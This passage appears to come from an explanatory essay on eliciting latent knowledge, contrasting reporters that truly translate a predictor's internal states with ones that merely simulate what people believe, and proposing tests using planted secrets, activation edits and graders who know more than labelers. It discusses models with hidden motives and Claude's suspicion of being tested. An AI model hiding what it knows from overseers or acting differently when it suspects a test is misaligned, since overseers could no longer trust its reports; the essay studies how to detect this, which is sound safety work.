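The owners can supply correct answers for the first two cases. If they include the third, they will probably label it wrongly, and training will favour the simulator. Even with perfect labels, training might settle on whichever reporter is easier to learn. Christiano and his co-authors considered penalising reporters that use a lot of computation, since a simulator has to model a person's whole line of reasoning. But translation could take even more if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours.

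This makes the natural abstraction hypothesis important. If the predictor has something close to the human concept of a diamond, a direct translator may only need to find it. If it doesn't, the translator has to build the concept out of unfamiliar parts, while the simulator can draw on the vast amount of text showing what people believe.

Activation oracles fit this description closely, since they learn from questions with known answers. After the summary stage, NLAs are rewarded for rebuilding the activation, not for agreeing with a person, which somewhat favors mentioning the theft. But if the difference between a stolen diamond and a safe one accounted for a thousandth of the variance, leaving it out would lower the NLA's score by at most about 0.001. Using those words to describe the walls could raise the score more.

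### Which tests could tell the two reporters apart

The secret-keeping models provide the strongest evidence so far that a model's internal states can be translated. A reporter that only predicted what an ordinary reader would conclude from the text would rarely guess the secret word or the hidden motive. But researchers can plant only secrets they understand. A reporter that simulated a well-informed auditor would also pass these tests, but would fail on concepts the auditor didn't understand.

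Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check directly whether Claude suspected a test, so they changed things that should affect its suspicion. When they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, the NLA's measure of suspicion stayed the same or fell. It rose when they strengthened an internal direction for being tested, and fell when they weakened it. This shows that the measure tracks something relevant. This method worked because people have a good idea of what makes a test look artificial, but they have no such idea about the quantity on page 40,212.

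Edits like the one from "reward" to "penalty" could also test whether an explanation is about the diamond or only about the camera image. In the vault example, researchers could change "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone" in an explanation and apply the difference to the predictor. If the edit changed the predictor's beliefs about the diamond, it should now predict that a guard who reached into the case would find nothing, while its forecast of the picture on the thief's screen should stay the same. If the edit changed only what the predictor expected the camera to show, the predicted picture would change instead. The edits would have to be much more precise than one that changes a rhyme half the time, and researchers would have to think of a check, like the guard reaching into the case, that doesn't depend on the camera.

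Researchers could also test a reporter by withholding information from the people who train it. People who saw only the camera's pictures would label its training examples, and people who could look inside the vault would grade its answers. A reporter that repeated the labelers' mistakes would be exposed as a simulator. Avoiding those mistakes would be valuable, but the reporter might manage it only because the gap between the two groups was small and familiar. With a superintelligence, no group of people could grade the answers this way.

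Load tests on sample beams could show the power-station firm that a reporter was reliable about beams. But the tests would be much weaker evidence that the reporter was right if it reported no deliberate weakness in the station, because a human simulator would report the same thing if there were a weakness that the engineers couldn't find.
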